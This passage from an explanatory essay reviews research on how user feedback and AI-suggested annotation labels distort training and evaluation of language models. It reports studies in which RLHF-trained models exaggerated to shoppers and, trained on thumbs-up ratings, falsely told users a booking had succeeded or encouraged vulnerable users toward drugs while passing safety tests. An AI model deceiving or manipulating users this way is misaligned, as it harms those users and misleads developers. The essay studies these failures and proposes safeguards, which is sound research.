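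Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the timing of the ratings. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. They therefore simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the rater first, so that a false promise exposed by the result would not raise the rating. Training with these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the value of purchases. In an online study, people who used chatbots trained this way also made better purchases and were more satisfied, although the ratings used to train those chatbots came from a language model.

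*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which includes a similar shopping task, reports that more than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These counts of misleading language do not measure how many people would have believed it.

### Annotators' ratings and users' approval

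The shoppers in Liang's experiment rated advice they had acted on. In standard RLHF, the raters are usually paid annotators who judge answers for the developer. Developers can train these annotators, give them guidelines and dismiss careless ones, as Wen's team did with their evaluators. Users who click a thumbs-up button are not supervised this way and may approve an answer because it flatters them or says what they hoped to hear.

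Developers have reasons to use this feedback anyway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it costs nothing to collect, fits a company's interest in satisfied customers and lets a model adapt to individuals. They trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the trip.

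In another task, simulated users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The model learned to encourage them when all of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% did, it learned to encourage those users while giving the others normal advice.

Even so few users can affect training, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 60 points among the 2% and lowers it by 80 points among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by about 77 points, so training would suppress it. Encouraging only the 2% would raise the average by 1.2 points, so training would reinforce it if the model could identify these users from what they wrote. A developer who looked at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss the change.

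Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, which did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were crude, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show what training can produce if some users give such feedback, but they don't measure how many real users do.

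Carroll worked on both this experiment and the re-analysis of Wen's. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval can make models mislead people, and say that this has already happened in production systems. Their doubt is about training on annotators' ratings. Wen's general reading reward falls between the two, because it came from Chatbot Arena's users, who choose their own questions but compare two answers instead of reacting to one. The false positive rate rose by 23.5 points with this reward, almost the same as the 24.1 points with the reward based on trained judges. Since neither reward model was given the story, this similarity is poor evidence about whether users or annotators are easier to exploit.

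Experiments with people support the concern that users reward agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes research from 2025 in which people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated it as less biased. If people give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them, training on those ratings will tend to make it agree more.

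*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested how such agreement affects novices solving problems. The researchers built two chatbots that behaved alike unless the user had a misconception, in which case one supported it and the other corrected it. The paper reports that the agreeable chatbot misled novices. However, its behaviour came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment does not show that training on approval would produce it.

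## Annotators whose AI-assisted labels become the reference answers

Most of the experiments above needed gold labels to tell helpful shifts from harmful ones. People usually write those labels, which is slow and expensive, so many projects now use pre-annotation, in which a language model labels the data first and human annotators review its suggestions. If annotators shift toward the suggestions, the shift becomes part of the gold label, and anyone who later scores a model against that label will count the model's influence as accuracy.

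### Suggested labels on a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect on a task where people can reasonably disagree. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose from 20 labels, which included one for speakers whose family and friends had influenced a health decision and one for mistrust of the vaccine. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

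One group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three forms: a line of text under the quotation, the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or highlighting on the answer form. Annotators could choose any labels.

Without assistance, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were shown. If the assisted groups chose all the suggested labels that the unassisted group chose, they also adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that the unassisted group had not chosen. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without assistance and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

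GPT-4's suggested labels did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quotation working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those working alone. On a second set of conversations, from Boston, suggestions again made annotators more confident but no faster.

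The shift changed what the labels seemed to show about the speakers. Unassisted annotators found four quotations in which someone based a health decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made this one of the more common motives instead of the rarest. A health department that read the assisted labels might spend money on publishing statistics, but it would have had little reason to do so if it had read the unassisted ones.

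Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same two unchanged models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, against both sets of labels using F1. This measure is twice the number of matching labels, divided by the total number of labels given by the model and the annotators. If each gives 10 labels and 6 match, F1 is 12/20, or 0.6. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

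It is harder to say whether the assisted labels were worse. People working alone may overlook some of the 20 labels, and a suggestion can remind them of one that fits. The unassisted annotators also agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard. But the gain in F1 is not evidence that GPT-4 was right, because it would have appeared whether annotators recognized good suggestions or simply accepted plausible ones.

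### Policy experts and trained linguists

Schroeder's team acknowledge that crowd workers may be easier to influence than specialists. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested four experts in international policy. They read interviews about AI policy in India and assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20. For each interview, one expert labelled the text unaided and another labelled it with GPT-4's topics already marked.

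Unaided experts agreed with 44.0% of the topics GPT-4 had assigned, and experts who saw its topics agreed with 71.4%. GPT-4 had assigned 57.7% of the topics that unaided experts chose and 79.5% of those that assisted experts chose. These figures give an F1 of about 0.50 without assistance and 0.75 with it, close to the results for crowd workers. There were only four experts, and each comparison is between two different experts, but agreement rose on all four interviews.

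Unlike the crowd workers, the experts read much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. They may have saved some of that time by thinking less about topics that GPT-4 had not marked.

An older experiment, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), provides stronger evidence of steering because it varied which system supplied the draft. The systems were parsers, programs that analyse a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on. The annotators were five students, most of them linguistics majors, with two months of training and five months of experience. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. The students did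 not know who or what had produced the drafts they corrected.

This gave three sets of gold labels for the same sentences. The table shows the share of words for which each parser got both the link and its type right, judged against each set.

| Draft that the student corrected | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's | 84.4% | 87.9% |

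The two parsers scored equally well on the first set of labels, but each was clearly ahead on labels that began as its own output. A researcher who had only the Turbo-based labels would have wrongly reported that Turbo led by more than four points. Both parsers also scored higher on labels based on the other's output than on labels based on a student's draft, probably because the parsers made some of the same mistakes and the students did not correct them.

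Berzak and colleagues also checked whether the labels had become worse. Where the sets disagreed, the fifth student ranked the options without knowing their origin, and preferred the version based on a student's draft in 57% to 64% of cases. That figure rose to 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers had produced, but the preference was slight where both parsers had produced the same analysis. It may therefore be safer to show annotators a suggestion that two differently built systems agree on, although this would still raise both systems' scores.

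### Planted errors on an objective task

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) counted how often annotators accepted wrong figures for the emissions a company reported in a given year. These emissions are a matter of fact, and experts had already established the correct figures. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific and showed each person ten tables from company reports, with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on those of real language models.

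Half of the annotators first saw three correct suggestions, and the other half first saw three wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one, and only these seven counted towards the results. Annotators judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. Annotators caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, they caught only 31%. In one table the suggestion was correct but seemed to break those rules, and 79% of annotators rejected it. If the four wrong suggestions included one error of each kind, annotators missed about a third of the errors. The overall accuracy then implies that they also rejected about a third of the correct suggestions,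 mostly in that one table.

Beck and colleagues required half of the annotators to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and these annotators rejected fewer suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes effort. That is accurate, but it omits that the same annotators also made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's, at 68% compared with 66%, but about the same in a regression that accounted for differences between annotators. The extra work made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong, and in this mix of good and bad suggestions the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

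Some annotators had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with favourable views missed more errors, while sceptical annotators made more needless corrections but were more accurate overall. The researchers describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. But most of the seven suggestions were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. As a hypothetical example, sceptics might miss 30% of errors and reject 36% of correct suggestions, while enthusiasts miss 40% and reject 30%. On Beck's seven tables, sceptics would then be 67% accurate and enthusiasts 64%. At the same rates, if nine in ten suggestions were correct, as they might be with a good model, sceptics would be 65% accurate and enthusiasts 69%.

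The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no effect on later judgments. Annotators may have judged each table on its own, or they may have held opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Early mistakes also lower trust only in people who notice them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no difference either, possibly because the task was hard or the bonus was small. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors annotators would have made on their own.

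Whether a task is objective or subjective matters less to annotators than to the people who use their labels. An annotator who does not know the emissions rules has as little basis for rejecting a plausible suggestion as one asked to judge a speaker's motives. An expert can later identify an incorrect emissions figure, but the majority vote determines the reference answers for the vaccine conversations, so once that vote has shifted, there may be nothing independent to check it against.

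### The arithmetic of contaminated labels

For numerical labels, the distortion follows from the weight of advice. Suppose a model's estimates differ by 10 points from what annotators would have said alone. If they see the model's estimate and move a fraction *w* of the way toward it, the remaining gap is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.4, a researcher who compares the model with the assisted labels will measure a gap of 6 points. If unassisted labels are the right standard, the model appears 40% more accurate than it is.

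For categories, what matters is how often annotators give way when they disagree with the model:

measured agreement = true agreement + (1 − true agreement) × share of disagreements in which annotators adopt the model's label

If unassisted annotators agree with the model on 70% of items, and assisted annotators adopt the model's label on a third of the other 30%, measured agreement rises to 80%.

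Inflated scores also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the unassisted labels are correct and a second model, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, matches 75% of them. On the 10% of items where annotators adopted the first model's mistake, that mistake is now the gold label. The second model loses credit for the three-quarters of those items that it got right, or 7.5 points, and may gain up to 2.5 points by making the same mistakes. Its measured score is therefore between 67.5% and 70%, at least 10 points below the first model's, even though the second model is more accurate.

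Annotators who see the same suggestion tend to agree because of it, so their agreement does not reveal the problem. Taking a majority vote can make the problem worse when most annotators miss the error. If five people independently check a suggestion and each has a 31% chance of catching the error, as with the emissions rules, a majority will catch it only about 18% of the time. If each has an 82% chance, as with the misspelled figures, a majority will catch it about 96% of the time.

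### Training the next model

Developers can also use assisted labels to train a new model. In the example above, a model that learned the labels perfectly would differ from unassisted annotators on 10% of items, compared with 30% for the old model. Assisted labels can therefore produce a better model, as long as annotators correct more of the old model's labels than they make worse. But the new model would score 100% against labels made this way, so the developer would not detect the remaining 10% difference.

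As the process is repeated, the remaining errors are increasingly those that people cannot recognize. If annotators catch 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another, and each new model reproduces exactly the errors they miss, 3% of the first kind and 48% of the second remain after two rounds.

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) give a general condition: when people answer with a model's help and the next model is trained on their answers, it improves if those answers are better than the current model's own and deteriorates if they are worse. The process stops at a stable point, where people with the model do exactly as well as the model itself. There can be several stable points, some of them poor, and a company that measures only how closely its model matches its people's answers cannot tell which one it has reached.

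Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 people choose which of 18 items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best possible answer, so the quality of every answer was known. The comparison group, which received no suggestions, averaged 90.9% of the maximum value. People averaged 89.4% with suggestions from a model that reached only 72%, and 92.6% with suggestions from one that reached 92%. The researchers estimate that performance would settle at about 92% if models were repeatedly retrained on AI-assisted answers.

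That is reassuring, but the whole cycle would end only about one point above what people achieved alone. The task also favours correction, because participants could see the total value of both their own packing and the suggested one, though some still submitted an answer worse than the suggestion. An annotator labelling a vaccine conversation has no comparable way to see that a label is wrong. The researchers also showed people suggestions from six models trained on perfect solutions and inferred the path between them. They did not run the cycle itself, in which people would get suggestions from a model trained on earlier participants' answers.

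### Keeping reference labels independent

The simplest safeguard is to have annotators record a label before they see the model's, and to keep that first label, since the revised one can still be wrong. Radiologists in Milan who judged mammograms first still gave up many correct readings for the AI's wrong ones, and Rosbach and colleagues found the same among some pathologists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the West Point military academy with the general public, who also made a judgment before seeing an AI's. Cadets switched from their first judgment to wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, and the public did so in 9.0%. Ignoring correct advice was more common, so revised labels may contain both kinds of error.

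These experiments tested people's decisions, and none of the annotation experiments above tested a blind first label as a way to build a dataset. Requiring one would remove most of the time saved by AI assistance, because annotators would have to do the full task before getting any help. A project could lose less time by requiring blind first labels only for the data it will use to test models, and letting annotators see suggestions from the start for the training data.

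Another safeguard is to have people label a random sample of items without suggestions. This is the best-supported way to detect the problem, because Schroeder, Choi and Berzak each found it by comparing assisted labels with unassisted ones. About 300 items labelled each way would usually be enough to detect a rise in agreement from 70% to 80%. The project can then report the model's score on the unassisted sample only. However, the sample does not show which assisted labels are wrong, and people also make mistakes without assistance.

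Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that unassisted labelling leaves experts without support in a tiring task, and that their standards drift as they work. She proposes that people decide what a good answer should contain and that a language model only search for it. An expert reads answers from several systems in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights important passages or writes notes. In her example, an expert reading about the avocado trade notes a rise in crime in Mexico. The model turns the note into a standard question, called a nugget, and the expert can edit the wording. The expert marks each nugget as essential, useful or something to avoid. The model then looks for each nugget in every answer and shows the matching quotations.

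This hides the model's opinion of what matters from the expert, and a person can check each match. Jain's fact-checking experiment gives the approach some indirect support, since quotations without a verdict did not noticeably steer raters. But Dietz describes a prototype and reports no user tests, so there is no evidence yet that the approach produces better labels or steers experts less.

The expert's criteria may not be fully independent either. Reading AI-written answers can suggest what a good answer looks like, as Dietz acknowledges, and an expert may not think of a point that every system left out. Earlier in their experiment, Choi and colleagues had experts draw up the list of topics. Two experts who saw GPT-4's list mostly kept, merged or deleted its topics and ended up with 12 between them, while two who worked without it ended up with 27. The final list of 20, which all four agreed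 on, included five topics missing from GPT-4's. Dietz's experts would see answers instead of proposed criteria, which may influence them less, but a fair test would have to compare their nuggets with ones written before reading any AI output.

Beck's team propose having one group decide whether each suggestion is right and another enter the corrections. Nobody would then have a reason to accept a wrong figure to save effort. The team did not test this, but half of their annotators judged suggestions without having to correct them, and those annotators were no more accurate than the rest. The second group would therefore also need to be free to restore correct suggestions that the first had rejected.
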